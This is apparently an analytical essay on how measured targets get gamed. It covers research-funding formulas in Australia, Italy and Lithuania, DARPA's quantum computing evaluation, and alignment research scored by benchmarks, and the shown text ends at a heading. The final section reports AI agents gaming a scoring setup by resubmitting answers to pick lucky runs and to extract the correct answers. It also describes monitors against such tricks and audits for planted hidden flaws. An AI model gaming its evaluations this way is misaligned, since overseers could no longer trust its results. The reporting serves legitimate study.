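Butler checked other explanations. Reforms in 1988 had turned colleges and institutes of technology into universities, but these new universities produced less than a third of the extra papers. Staff numbers were growing no faster than before. In every field except medicine, the largest increase was in the least cited journals. The national research agency CSIRO, the hospitals and the government laboratories had no such formula, and they showed no similar turning point.

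The comparison with CSIRO and the hospitals is the strongest part of Butler's case, because a change in the index would have affected them too. But the comparison does not rule out changes that affected only universities. For example, the 1995 formula also rewarded universities for graduate students, and more students would probably have written more papers.

Another reason for doubt is that in 1996 the publication count decided only about half a percent of the universities' block grants, which seems a small incentive for a whole profession to change its habits. But research money was tight, and universities also used publication counts to divide funds internally, so departments may have felt more pressure than the national formula alone would have created.

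Citation data cannot show how much of the extra output came from gaming, such as splitting one paper into several, and how much came from researchers writing up results they would otherwise not have published.

In 1999 an Australian government discussion paper proposed dropping the publication count because it had probably increased volume "at the expense of quality". The universities' association objected. Over half of the universities, mainly smaller ones, received more than the standard 10 percent of their main research allocation through publications, and one received over 40 percent. The government kept the count. The University of Central Queensland, however, later complained that collecting and checking its publication data cost more than the publications earned.

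### The dispute over Australia's citations

Butler's best-known claim was that Australian research had lost influence. She measured this by relative citation impact, which is a country's share of the world's citations divided by its share of the world's papers. In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), she reported that Australia's share of papers had grown by 25 percent in a decade, while its citation impact had fallen from sixth among 11 OECD countries in 1988 to tenth by 1993, and the gap to ninth place was still widening. Gareev and Peker (2023) explain in *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* that she attributed the decline to Australians publishing in lower-impact journals, and blamed the funding system for that choice.

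The dates do not fit this claim well. Australia had fallen to tenth place by 1993, the year universities began reporting their publications and two years before those counts began to earn them money. In February 1995 the Australian Academy of Science commissioned a follow-up to a review by Paul Bourke and Butler, which had asked whether citation figures for 1985 to 1992 pointed to a crisis. LabOnline's *The performance of Australian science*, a news report on Butler's work, states that citations grew in line with publications in the 1990s but did not make up the loss of the late 1980s. A formula introduced in 1995 could have slowed the recovery, but it could hardly have caused the original loss.

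Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding*, repeated the analysis with a longer time series and rejected Butler's conclusion. They found that Australia had increased both its share of the world's papers and the quality of its research after performance-based funding began. They had trouble finding the decline even in a reconstruction of Butler's data. They concluded that such funding, if it affects quality at all, improves it. According to Purnell (2019), in *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings*, they measured the impact of individual articles and argued that Butler had looked too soon after the policy changed.

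In a reply that Purnell also summarizes, Butler argued that universities knew the new rules were coming and responded before the rules formally took effect. She also denied that papers in low-impact journals were necessarily of low quality. She wrote that Australian output had grown in high-impact journals too, but more slowly than in low-impact ones.

Part of the disagreement may come from using different measures, because total and average impact can move in opposite directions. Suppose a country publishes 25 papers in each of Butler's four groups of journals, and papers in those groups receive an average of 8, 4, 2 and 1 citations. The country's papers then have 375 citations in total, or 3.75 each. If its output grows by the percentages in the table's last column, it will have about 150 papers and 499 citations. The total has risen by a third, and the country has more papers in the best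 journals, but the average has fallen to 3.3.

The example cannot fully reconcile the two sides, because van den Besselaar and colleagues found that average impact per paper had risen as well. But that average depends on whether a study measures impact by citations to the papers or by the journals that published them. Gareev and Peker compared both measures in Russian regions from 2009 to 2021. Higher citation scores were associated with more papers per researcher over the usual range of scores, while a larger share of papers in top-ranked journals was associated with fewer. Two studies of the same researchers could therefore reach different conclusions about whether quality and quantity conflict, although Gareev and Peker's results are correlations from a different country.

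Martin (2017) tried to reconcile the two sides in *When social scientists disagree*. According to Gareev and Peker, Martin thought Butler's critics had somewhat overstated her claims.

Both sides agree that Australia published more and that citations are a fairly reliable proxy for quality in groups as large as a country. They disagree about when the policy began to affect behavior and whether it lowered average impact. Butler's finding that publication grew in less cited journals looks solid, but her claim that the formula reduced Australia's impact does not. The opposite claim, that the funding raised quality, is no better established, because a longer time series also includes later changes, such as the near tripling of formula funding in 2001.

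Some Australians called the figures good news because the country's presence in the best journals had also grown. Butler replied that the government had designed the formula to reward quality, which a publication count does not measure. The reanalysis does little to weaken her objection, because even if Australian research improved, the formula would have paid just as much for papers that nobody read.

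### Paying more for better journals

One possible remedy is to pay more for papers in better journals. From 1989, Spain gave researchers salary bonuses for publishing in roughly the top third of journals in their field. Spanish output rose well above its long-term trend, and Butler accepted that the policy had met its aims of producing more papers and making the research system more international.

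Norway introduced a formula that paid universities more for publications in a higher tier of outlets. *Science of science* (2022), a review of research on citations and evaluation, describes a comparison of Norway and Australia by Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch. They found neither a fall in impact nor a shift to lower-impact journals in Norway, which suggests that Australia's problems came from its flat rate and not from paying for publications as such.

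This finding is also disputed. In *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, van den Besselaar and Sandström argued that the comparison's own evidence contradicted its conclusion, and Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2017) responded in the same journal with *Reply to van den Besselaar and Sandström*. The two countries also introduced their formulas about a decade apart and differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the extra payment.

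### Italy's citation thresholds

Italy tied researchers' own careers to citations. A 2010 law created a national evaluation agency, ANVUR, and the National Scientific Habilitation, a qualification researchers must obtain before applying for a post as associate or full professor. *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019) describes the rules and what happened to Italian citations afterwards.

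In science, medicine and engineering, ANVUR counts a candidate's journal articles and citations and calculates an h-index, the largest number h for which the candidate has h papers with at least h citations each. The candidate has to exceed a threshold on two of these three indicators. At first, each threshold was the median for people who already held the rank the candidate was seeking. A committee of five, whose members also have to pass thresholds, then makes the final decision.

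This is closer to a milestone than Australia's formula was, because a candidate either passes or fails. The rules also count self-citations. If nine of a researcher's papers have at least 10 citations and a tenth has nine, the h-index is 9. The researcher can raise it to 10 by citing the tenth paper once in a new article.

Self-citation is the simplest way to game the thresholds, but researchers can also form citation clubs, whose members agree to cite one another. A count of self-citations misses these clubs, because the members may never have written a paper together. Baccini and colleagues therefore measured citations within a whole country. They defined a country's "inwardness" as:

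inwardness = (citations from papers with at least one author in the country / all citations to the country's papers) × 100

If Italian papers receive 10 citations, and three come from papers with an Italian author, Italy's inwardness is 30 percent. Some inwardness is normal, since researchers build on their own work and that of nearby colleagues. A sudden rise that other countries did not share would suggest gaming.

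Italy's inwardness rose from 20.62 percent for papers published in 2000, sixth among the 11 G10 countries, to 30.73 percent for papers published in 2016, second only to the United States. The table shows the rise in percentage points, with an average calculated from Baccini and colleagues' published country figures.

| Country | 2000–2008 | 2008–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.82 | 8.29 |
| Germany | 1.69 | 5.47 |
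| United Kingdom | 1.45 | 4.40 |
| France | 1.57 | 2.68 |
| United States | 0.14 | 2.87 |
| Average of the ten countries other than Italy | 1.18 | 3.55 |

(The published table has identical figures for Sweden and Switzerland, probably by mistake, but correcting one of them would be unlikely to change the average much.)

Italy rose only slightly faster than the other countries before 2008, by 0.6 points over eight years, and much faster afterwards, by 4.7 points. After 2008, it had the largest increase of any country in 23 of 27 research fields, with physics and astronomy among the four exceptions.

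The rise began around 2010, although the government announced the new criteria in 2011 and opened the first round in 2012. Baccini and colleagues argue that a researcher who started citing more strategically in 2012 would cite papers from 2009 or 2010, so the change would show up in the figures for those years. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the timing a less precise test of whether the new criteria caused the rise.

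Baccini and colleagues considered two other explanations. The first is international collaboration, which raises inwardness because a paper by French and Italian researchers counts as domestic for both countries when either cites it. But Italian collaboration did not rise unusually fast, and by 2016 Italy had the lowest level of the European countries in the group. The second is that Italian researchers moved into narrower topics, where most of the people able to cite them were Italian. They had no direct evidence against this, but thought it unlikely that almost every field had specialized at once, and only in Italy.

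They did not test a third explanation, growth in Italian output. They note that countries with more papers tend to have higher inwardness, because there are more domestic papers to cite their work. If Italy's output grew faster than other countries' after 2010, its inwardness would have risen somewhat even without gaming.

Evidence on individual researchers makes strategic citation a more likely explanation. Baccini and colleagues cite Seeber and others, who studied four Italian research areas and found that scientists who needed to meet the thresholds for a post or promotion significantly increased their self-citations after 2010. Another study found that self-citation among Italian engineers peaked in 2013, around the second round of the habilitation. Growth in national output would not easily explain either pattern.

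Most of this would be gaming rather than misreporting, because the citations are real and the rules allowed them. But inwardness counts self-citations, citations within citation clubs and ordinary citations to colleagues together, so it doesn't measure how common each kind of gaming was.

Baccini and colleagues also draw a lesson about using several indicators at once, a common recommendation for preventing gaming: citation behavior changed in Italy even though it used three indicators, followed by a committee's judgment. The choice of indicators may explain much of this, since a candidate needs to pass only two thresholds, and extra citations raise both the citation count and, if aimed at the right papers, the h-index. Three indicators offer little more protection than one if a single tactic can raise enough of them to pass.

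### What before-and-after comparisons can show

These studies can show when behavior changed, by how much and in which fields. To attribute the change to a new rule, a study must also estimate what would have happened without that rule. Academic publishing was changing everywhere. Fire and Guestrin (2018), in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, counted about 174,000 papers published in 1950 and more than 7 million in 2014. They also found longer author lists and more self-citations. Italian self-citations would probably have risen somewhat even without the new rules.

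Publication counts can also rise because a citation database starts covering more sources. Purnell studied a surge in conference papers from Indonesia, where promotion guidelines had treated them like journal articles even though they were often quicker and easier to publish. To account for the database adding conferences, Purnell measured conference papers as a share of each country's output and compared Indonesia with its neighbors. The share rose far more in Indonesia than anywhere else in Southeast Asia.

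A comparison group removes changes that affect everyone. Butler used CSIRO and the hospitals, and Baccini and colleagues used other rich countries. Checchi et al. (2019) used a more formal version, difference-in-differences, with countries that had not adopted performance-based funding as the controls. This method subtracts the change in the controls from the change in the adopting countries over the same period. It still gives the wrong answer if the adopting countries were already on a different path or made other reforms at the same time. Italy's 2010 law, for example, reorganized much of its university system.

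If Australian universities began responding to the policy early, in 1992, a study that treats 1992 to 1994 as the pre-policy period will underestimate the policy's effect. But a researcher who chooses the starting date after seeing the data can make many different trends look like effects of the policy.

Introducing a rule in some universities before others, in random order, would allow a better comparison, but none of the three countries did this.

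Even a well-designed comparison needs a measure of quality that the policy has not distorted. Australia's formula in the 1990s paid for papers but not citations, so citations could still be a fairly independent measure of the extra papers' quality. Italy rewarded citations directly, so a rise in Italian citations after 2011 might reflect better research or more citation clubs, and there was no way to tell which from the citation count alone.

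### Lithuania's cycle of rules and responses

*Incentivising, excluding, and enduring* (Dagienė, Larivière and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers in Lithuania responded to performance-based funding from 2005 to 2022, and how the government responded to them in turn. It draws on policy documents, publication data and 57 interviews with policymakers, civil servants, research administrators and researchers.

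Lithuania wanted to break with its Soviet-era research system and join international science. From 1993 to 2004 it gave credit for papers in an approved list of national journals, which critics said favored quantity over quality. By the early 2000s the government was relying heavily on articles in journals indexed in the Web of Science database. This suited physicists better than historians because the database covered the humanities and social sciences poorly. Senior scholars took the government to the Constitutional Court, and a 2007 ruling relaxed the requirement for those fields until 2015.

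From 2005 to 2009, Lithuania had a list of approved international databases, which gave Lithuanian journals a reason to publish in English and apply to be included in those databases. Starting in 2009, some university journals entered Web of Science. Their papers now counted as international, although Lithuanians still edited the journals and Lithuanian universities still published them. The government canceled the list and set stricter citation thresholds.

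It then let expert panels refuse credit for papers in suspect journals. The panels looked for journals that published too much work from their own institution or had inflated their impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Between 2012 and 2019 the authorities suspended 156 journals, and papers in those journals then earned institutions nothing. Universities responded by paying researchers for articles in higher-ranked foreign journals, and researchers moved to new outlets, according to Leiden Madtrics' *Insular policy feedback*, a summary by the study's authors.

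Not all of this was gaming. A journal that switches to English may find foreign readers, and a bonus for publishing in a well-ranked foreign journal could serve the original aim of joining international science. The university journals are a clearer case of gaming, because they raised the count of international papers without making the research much more international.

Rules for books were also flawed. *Prestige of scholarly book publishers* (2020) reports that one official list counted a monograph publisher as prestigious if it had at least five journals in ISI's citation reports. This made a company's success with journals a proxy for the quality of its books. The government withdrew the list in 2010.

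Dagienė and colleagues blame the cycle on the people who made the rules. Lithuania's research system is small, and the same senior scholars often worked as researchers, ran institutions, evaluated others and advised the government. They could shape the criteria to their own advantage, and they understood each new rule well enough to adapt to it almost at once. DARPA's arrangement was stronger because NIST, which scored its tests, had no team competing in them. Dagienė and colleagues conclude that replacing one indicator with another will achieve little while the same people write the rules and benefit from them.

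Interviewees could explain why they acted as they did, which citation data cannot show. But the interviews do not establish how Lithuanian research would have developed under another system. The number of Lithuanian papers in Web of Science increased considerably, and some of that growth may have been a real improvement. Interviewees may also have found it easier to describe other people's gaming than their own.

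Lithuania kept using metrics partly for the same political reason as DARPA: officials have to justify how they spend public money. Leiden Madtrics suggests that larger countries have some protection from this cycle because their policymakers and researchers are further apart. The study covers only one small country, so it cannot test that idea. Australia has a much larger research system, yet its universities persuaded the government in 1999 to keep the publication count it had planned to drop.

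## DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative: testing company claims against a practical goal

The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) is a DARPA program to find out whether any company can build a useful quantum computer by 2033. When it started in July 2024, companies were reporting their progress in numbers that had little to do with usefulness. DARPA instead chose to test whether a computer would be worth more than it costs. No such computer exists yet, so DARPA's experts have to judge designs, plans and prototypes.

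A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. For some problems, such as simulating molecules or breaking common kinds of encryption, it should need far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. But qubits make frequent errors, so most designs combine many physical qubits into each reliable qubit to make the machine "fault-tolerant", or able to calculate correctly despite the errors.

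### What the usual measures leave out

The simplest measure is the number of qubits in a machine. Atom Computing says it has built systems with more than 1,200 qubits (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). The qubit count doesn't measure how often operations fail. If each operation fails once in 1,000 times, a program of 1,000 operations runs without an error about 37 percent of the time, and a program of 10,000 operations does so about once in 22,000 attempts. Useful programs may need billions of operations.

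IBM's quantum volume score takes errors into account. Testers run random programs that have as many steps as qubits and find the largest one the machine can run accurately enough. The score doubles with each extra qubit, so a score of 1,024 means 10 qubits and 10 steps. Testers check the results by simulating the same program on an ordinary computer, so a machine can earn a score only on programs that an ordinary computer can also run.

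Companies also compare their quantum computers with ordinary ones on specially chosen tasks. In 2019 Google's 53-qubit machine took 200 seconds to sample the output of a random program, a task Google estimated would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. IBM replied that a supercomputer could do it in two and a half days. Google had chosen the task for its difficulty, and nobody needed the result, whichever estimate was right.

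A company can improve on all three measures without gaming them and still not show that its machine will ever be useful. Shortly after QBI began, Sutor (2024), in *Quantum Computing Benchmarks*, asked whether existing systems were too small to predict the performance of the powerful machines people eventually want. This is the problem of extremal Goodhart. DARPA didn't try to design a better score. In *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)* (2024), Joe Altepeter, the program's first manager, told applicants that QBI would not focus on tracking incremental improvements.

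### A computer worth more than it costs

QBI's criterion is a "utility-scale" quantum computer, which DARPA defines as one whose computational value exceeds its cost. DARPA told applicants in its *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2024) that it thinks of this value in dollars and expected them to describe their own way of estimating it. Stoutimore (2025), in *The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)*, put scientific usefulness at more than $10 million and industrial usefulness at more than $1 billion, but did not say how long a machine would have to produce that value.

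DARPA does not have to rely entirely on the companies for these estimates. An earlier program documented more than 200 possible applications, and by September 2024 DARPA had chosen about 15 to study, including rocket fuel, catalysts and coatings that prevent corrosion. According to DARPA (2024), the research teams published their papers and software, so outsiders can check the teams' assumptions.

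The criterion is much closer to the goal than a qubit count is. If a machine existed, DARPA could see what people used it for and how much they would pay to use it. But QBI's payments end before anyone has to build one.

### From a report to hardware

A company goes through three stages. In Stage A, it has six months to describe a complete machine, including its components, how they fit together and how the machine would work. The first applicants submitted written abstracts and gave daylong presentations to government experts. In April 2025, DARPA chose 18 companies, and it later added Google and the French company Quandela.

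*Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), DARPA's latest call for applicants, offers a Stage A company up to $150,000 for a first meeting, $500,000 for a design review in the fourth month and $350,000 for a final report. DARPA's physicists examine parts of the design in depth. Systems engineers rate 50 items on a five-step scale from "does not meet" to "greatly exceeds", and a third group estimates what the machine would be worth. By July 2025 the evaluation team had more than 290 members from DARPA and 11 other organizations, equivalent to about 138 full-time staff.

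In Stage B, which takes about a year, the company writes a research plan, lists the risks and proposes prototypes that would show it had overcome them. Altepeter said the experts would look at whether a company could "go the distance" and "not just meet next year's milestones". DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) names 11 companies that had entered this stage by November 2025.

In Stage C, the government team tests components, hardware and major prototypes, which DARPA estimates will take three years. A company passes if DARPA considers it ready to start the final design and construction of a utility-scale computer. Two companies, Microsoft and PsiQuantum, entered Stage C through a pilot program, after more than 50 experts had examined their plans (DARPA (2025)). On October 7, 2026, DARPA added Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ.

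| Stage | What DARPA judges | Most it pays one company | Companies chosen | Active on October 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The concept | $1 million | 20 | 2 |
| B | The research plan | $15 million | 11 | 7 |
| C | Hardware and prototypes | $300 million | 6 | 6 |

DARPA also limits Stage C payments in any year to half of what the company spends on developing its quantum computer. A company would have to spend $200 million a year to collect the full $300 million in three years. This makes it hard for a company to rely on DARPA alone, because at least half of the development money has to come from elsewhere. It also gives the company a reason to classify as much of its spending as it can as quantum computer development.

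DARPA assesses each company against the criteria, not its competitors, so several or none can pass. This protects unusual approaches better than a yearly ranking would. Stoutimore noted that, by conventional wisdom, neither Microsoft nor PsiQuantum had a serious chance of success. Microsoft wants to build qubits from an engineered state of matter, and PsiQuantum uses light. If DARPA had required a certain number of working qubits in 2024, it would probably have favored companies with more conventional machines.

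### Where gaming could still enter

Value is the easiest figure for a company to overestimate. Suppose a machine would cost $500 million to build and run, and the company expects it to produce chemistry results worth $50 million a year for 15 years. The total is $750 million, so the design passes. If ordinary computers could produce results worth half as much, the machine would add only $375 million and the design would fail. In its 2026 call for applicants, DARPA acknowledged that for most proposed applications, nobody had completed a rigorous comparison with the best methods for ordinary computers.

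The size of an industry is weak evidence of how much a quantum computer would be worth to it. Stoutimore's slides list pharmaceuticals as a $145 billion market. A quantum computer that added 1 percent to that would be worth $1.45 billion and easily clear the industrial threshold, while one that added a hundredth of a percent would be worth $14.5 million. Nobody can yet measure which figure is closer to the truth. A company that picks the more favorable one may sincerely believe it, so gaming would be hard to distinguish from optimism.

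Costs are equally uncertain, since they depend on factories, cooling systems and components that may not exist yet. Altepeter's sample scorecard from September 2024 had headings for supply chains and research plans but none for cost. Stoutimore's sample from July 2025 included one. Both were only illustrations, but the later version is clearly better because cost is half of DARPA's criterion.

The deadline also gives companies an incentive to sound confident about finishing by 2033. In 2024 one applicant asked DARPA what a company should do if it expected to finish in 2036, and listed several options, including "exaggerate and apply with a claim of a 2033 delivery date". DARPA recommended describing what the company would build by 2036, what it would have finished by 2033 and how it might go faster. That was sensible advice, but it did not remove the incentive.

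Hardware tests in Stage C should expose many of these exaggerations, but each company's own plan partly determines the tests. *DARPA Adds 4 Companies to QBI's Final Stage* (Edwards, 2026) reports that IonQ's agreement runs through 2029 and that DARPA will test several generations of the company's machines against IonQ's own technical road map. A company could make such tests easier by promising less for each year, as an ARPA-E team could in its first negotiation. DARPA guards against this with its Stage B review, in which experts assess whether the promised steps would lead to a useful computer by 2033.

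Outsiders can check very little of this. Companies give DARPA their most sensitive data on condition that it stays within the agency and the evaluation team. The evaluators need permission from both DARPA and the company to publish the company's confidential information, but the company is generally free to publish its own data. A company could therefore misreport its results to the public by announcing a good test result and keeping quiet about a bad one, even if DARPA had seen everything.

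Some secrecy is unavoidable, because companies would not show DARPA their designs if competitors could read them. But DARPA could explain why it promoted a company without revealing its design. A company also disappears from DARPA's public list when it finishes a stage and returns only if it signs a new contract, so outsiders cannot tell from the list whether a missing company has failed or is still negotiating.

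### The companies, the critics and the referees

Promotion is valuable to a company even before DARPA pays it anything. OODA Loop's *Quantum computing jolted by DARPA decision on most viable companies* described investors waiting for the Stage B list and said the list had enormous implications for the industry. A speaker in *DARPA backs multiple quantum paths in benchmarking initiative* said that investors and customers struggle to assess quantum computing companies themselves, and that programs like QBI can make the assessment for them.

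The companies have presented their promotion to Stage C as an endorsement. In a press release, IBM (2026) said that reaching Stage C "validates the strength of IBM's path", and IonQ's chief executive called it a significant vote of confidence. Both had passed reviews of their concepts and plans, which is some evidence in their favor, but Stage C is where DARPA finds out whether the hardware works. Micah Stoutimore, who now runs the program, described it as the point "where we begin moving from plans to proof".

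Supporters think the industry needs DARPA as an umpire. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DARPA's QBI Cuts Through the Quantum Hype* (2025) praised the program as a rubric that can "call balls and strikes", and Altepeter promised that his team would do all it could to show that the companies' plans would not work. A more skeptical article, *We all want Quantum Benchmarks*, argues that the government agencies judging this industry are also its customers, investors or both. The article wrongly says that Stages A and B came without funding, but its point about the agencies' overlapping roles is fair. In October 2026, while DARPA was still testing PsiQuantum's technology, the Pentagon, DARPA's parent department, announced a conditional commitment to lend the company $150 million.

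DARPA has rules against the more obvious conflicts of interest. A contractor cannot advise the agency and do research for it at the same time, and DARPA's support contractors must not be affiliated with a QBI company or its direct competitors. But DARPA assembled the evaluation team itself, whereas NIST had run the tests in DARPA's speech programs. Illinois, a partner in the evaluation, is building a $500 million quantum technology park and would benefit if the industry grew.

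The evaluators also help the companies they evaluate. DARPA calls Stage C "Validation and Co-Design", and told applicants that it expected every stage to be collaborative. It aims to finish Stage C with a "mutual agreement" that the company is ready to manufacture. Evaluators who have spent three years helping to improve a design will understand it very well, but may find it harder to conclude that it won't work.

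### Results so far

DARPA has become much more optimistic. In September 2024, it thought a utility-scale quantum computer was unlikely by 2033. In DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (March 2026), Stoutimore said it "now seems likely" that someone would build one. In October, DARPA wrote on the program's website that the odds of at least one company succeeding were better than even.

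DARPA reasons that the companies face different obstacles, so they are unlikely to all fail together. If six companies each had an independent 15 percent chance, the probability of at least one success would be 62 percent. This argument is stronger for building the machine than for making it worth its cost. If ordinary computers turn out to be good enough for the most valuable applications, every company will have the same problem. The companies are also not fully independent. Microsoft, itself in Stage C, will supply Atom Computing with algorithm support and error-correction codes as part of the program.

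Atom Computing's history can support more than one view of DARPA's judgment. *DARPA Selects 3 Design Concepts for Utility-Scale Quantum Systems* (Bennet, 2023) lists it as one of three companies in the pilot's first phase. DARPA took only Microsoft and PsiQuantum into the next phase (DARPA, 2023), and the website PostQuantum describes Atom Computing as eliminated. Less than three years later, the company reached Stage C. It may have improved a great deal, in which case DARPA was right both times and right to let it reapply. DARPA may also have misjudged it in 2023, or be misjudging it now. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the evaluations.

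The program is too young to show whether its design works. DARPA has rejected some companies and promoted others, but nobody has built a utility-scale computer, and none of the six companies in Stage C has publicly completed that stage. Even a pass would be only a prediction until the company built the machine and people used it. Judging DARPA's predictions would require comparing them with what all the companies, including those it rejected, achieved by 2033. DARPA has said it will report its findings to other parts of the US government, which could make that comparison even if the public could not.

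## Alignment research scored by numbers: proposals and results up to 2026

DARPA could define a useful quantum computer by comparing its value with its cost. AI alignment has no comparable definition of success, though funders want one. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, Britain's AI Security Institute, which funds alignment research, asks researchers to turn the field's conceptual challenges into "concrete, measurable tasks". By 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic had given such tasks to AI agents, and the agents tried hundreds of methods to raise a score.

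### Safety scores that rise with capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared safety benchmarks with tests of general ability across dozens of language models. On many safety benchmarks, the more capable models scored higher. A company could therefore train a larger model, do no safety work, and report the better score as progress on safety.

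For example, a benchmark might count how often a model repeats common myths. A larger model has learned more facts and will repeat fewer myths, but it may be just as likely to lie. A funder who paid for higher scores would mostly be paying for larger models.

Ren and others responded in 2025 with MASK, a benchmark designed to separate honesty from accuracy. It tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true, so knowing more facts is not enough to score well. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and still found significant shortcomings. They urged researchers to identify what benchmarks cannot measure and to connect each score more carefully with the risk it is supposed to represent.

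### The case for an agreed measure

Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wants his field to have a number that everyone tries to improve. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), he pointed out that people who design AI architectures already have one in perplexity, and that their colleagues accept lower perplexity as likely progress. Without such a number, alignment researchers struggle to tell which approaches deserve more money or whether their own project is working. They also struggle to bring in newcomers, and rely heavily on the opinions of a few leading figures.

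His proposal covers alignment auditing, the search for hidden goals or unwanted behaviors in an AI model. Researchers first train a model to have a known flaw. An AI agent that has not been told about the flaw then investigates the model many times, and its score is the share of attempts in which it finds the flaw. To test a new auditing tool, researchers give it to the agent and see whether the score rises.

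Marks admitted that the field was not ready for this. It had only one high-quality flawed model for open-ended audits, and his team had used that model both to develop the auditing agent and to test it. He estimated that the model had taken 8 to 12 person-months to build. He also worried that researchers would develop methods that worked only on planted flaws. As one remedy, he suggested testing auditing agents on released models in which users had found real problems.

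Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, strongly disagreed in the comments. He wanted junior researchers to understand misalignment better than anyone else, "not to optimize on proxies that someone else has designed", and he expected those proxies to be bad. He thought a bad metric was worse than none because it leads people astray. He also argued that the bigger a scientific advance is, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve. Robert Kahn had made much the same case at DARPA in 1982.

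Marks agreed that bad metrics were worse than none, but thought Ngo should explain what was wrong with the particular measure Marks was proposing. He added that researchers can show an insight is real by solving a problem nobody else can solve, as the physicists who built the atomic bomb did. But an agent's success at finding planted flaws does not show that it can find flaws nobody planted.

Ngo's general argument goes too far. Speech researchers made steady progress after 1986 while testing themselves as often as every hour, because the word errors they counted were close to what they wanted to reduce. Two other commenters addressed the narrower question of whether an auditing score would measure its goal as closely.

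Ryan Greenblatt feared that the flawed models would differ too much from the dangerous ones. The models of 2025 were bad at hiding their aims, so an auditor could often expose them by testing their behavior alone, and he did not expect this to work on the systems that worried him most. Fabien Roger expected most auditing methods to find a given flaw either almost always or almost never. If so, a rise in the success rate from 50 to 60 percent means little, and the valuable work is building models whose flaws no existing method can find. Marks agreed that building such models was the hard part.

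These objections matter more to a funder than Ngo's do. If Roger is right, a team's chance of passing a milestone such as "find the flaw in 60 percent of attempts" would depend mainly on who chose the flaw, much as the 1976 error rates depended on who chose the grammar.

### The first trial with AI agents

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents did the research and tried to raise the score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave them a problem in which a weak AI model has to teach a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

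score = (student taught by the weak model − weak model) / (student taught with correct answers − weak model)

A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents then reached 0.97 in five days, at a total cost of about $18,000.

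The agents had been working on data about which chatbot answers people prefer. Anthropic tested their two best methods on other subjects, with mixed results, according to its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code, the latter twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code. A trial on one of Anthropic's own commercial models produced no significant improvement. Anthropic's summary describes the method in that trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78.

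The agents also exploited the scoring in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers as often as they liked, and some used this to pick out lucky runs or to learn about the correct answers from the scores. Others found patterns in the mathematics and coding data that let them skip the teacher. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. Limiting submissions would have helped only if the limit had been around 10 in hundreds of hours of work.

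Unlike DARPA's speech teams, the agents were raising their score on the test itself, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. The 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence, because the agents had not developed the method on that data. But testing on held-out data does not always reveal shortcuts, since some worked just as well on harder mathematics and coding problems that the researchers had set aside.

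### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

Anthropic's next study protected the test much better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five agents to work on ten problems, one at a time, for up to 48 hours each. The problems included deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth). For each problem, the agents tried to improve a small open model. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on a single chip.

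Three to five benchmarks measured each problem. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model gave honest answers 40 percent of the time before training and 70 percent afterwards, the method had closed half the gap to 100 percent. Chen and colleagues combined the shares closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. A method that closes 80, 80 and 10 percent of three gaps has an ordinary average of 57 percent but a geometric mean of 40 percent. A method that fails to improve any one of the benchmarks scores zero overall, so an agent could not win by concentrating on the easiest one.

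This design avoids the problem that Ren and colleagues found, because it compares each model with itself before training rather than with a larger model. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

The agents knew the names of the scored benchmarks but never saw the questions. A separate AI monitor read their code before each training run and blocked any method that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. For each problem, Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark secret. They then tested the best methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also tested these methods with Petri, an automated audit in which another AI model invents new scenarios and talks to the model being tested.

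Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the problem. The top-scoring method for each of the ten problems also beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The selected methods did better in almost all the Petri audits, and the gains held on the larger models. So the agents had changed how the models behaved rather than merely learning to pass particular tests.

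Chen and colleagues chose each secret benchmark to test the same kind of failure in a new setting, which made the benchmarks less demanding. A method that stopped a model from lying under pressure did not also have to stop it from lying when instructed to. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model might well undergo.

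Anthropic ran the agents, chose the benchmarks and did the scoring, so the study had no neutral tester, though its code is public. Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, on Anthropic's blog, that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The paper's description of the benchmarks as "pre-specified" is more accurate, because fallible humans chose them.

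### The comparison with human researchers

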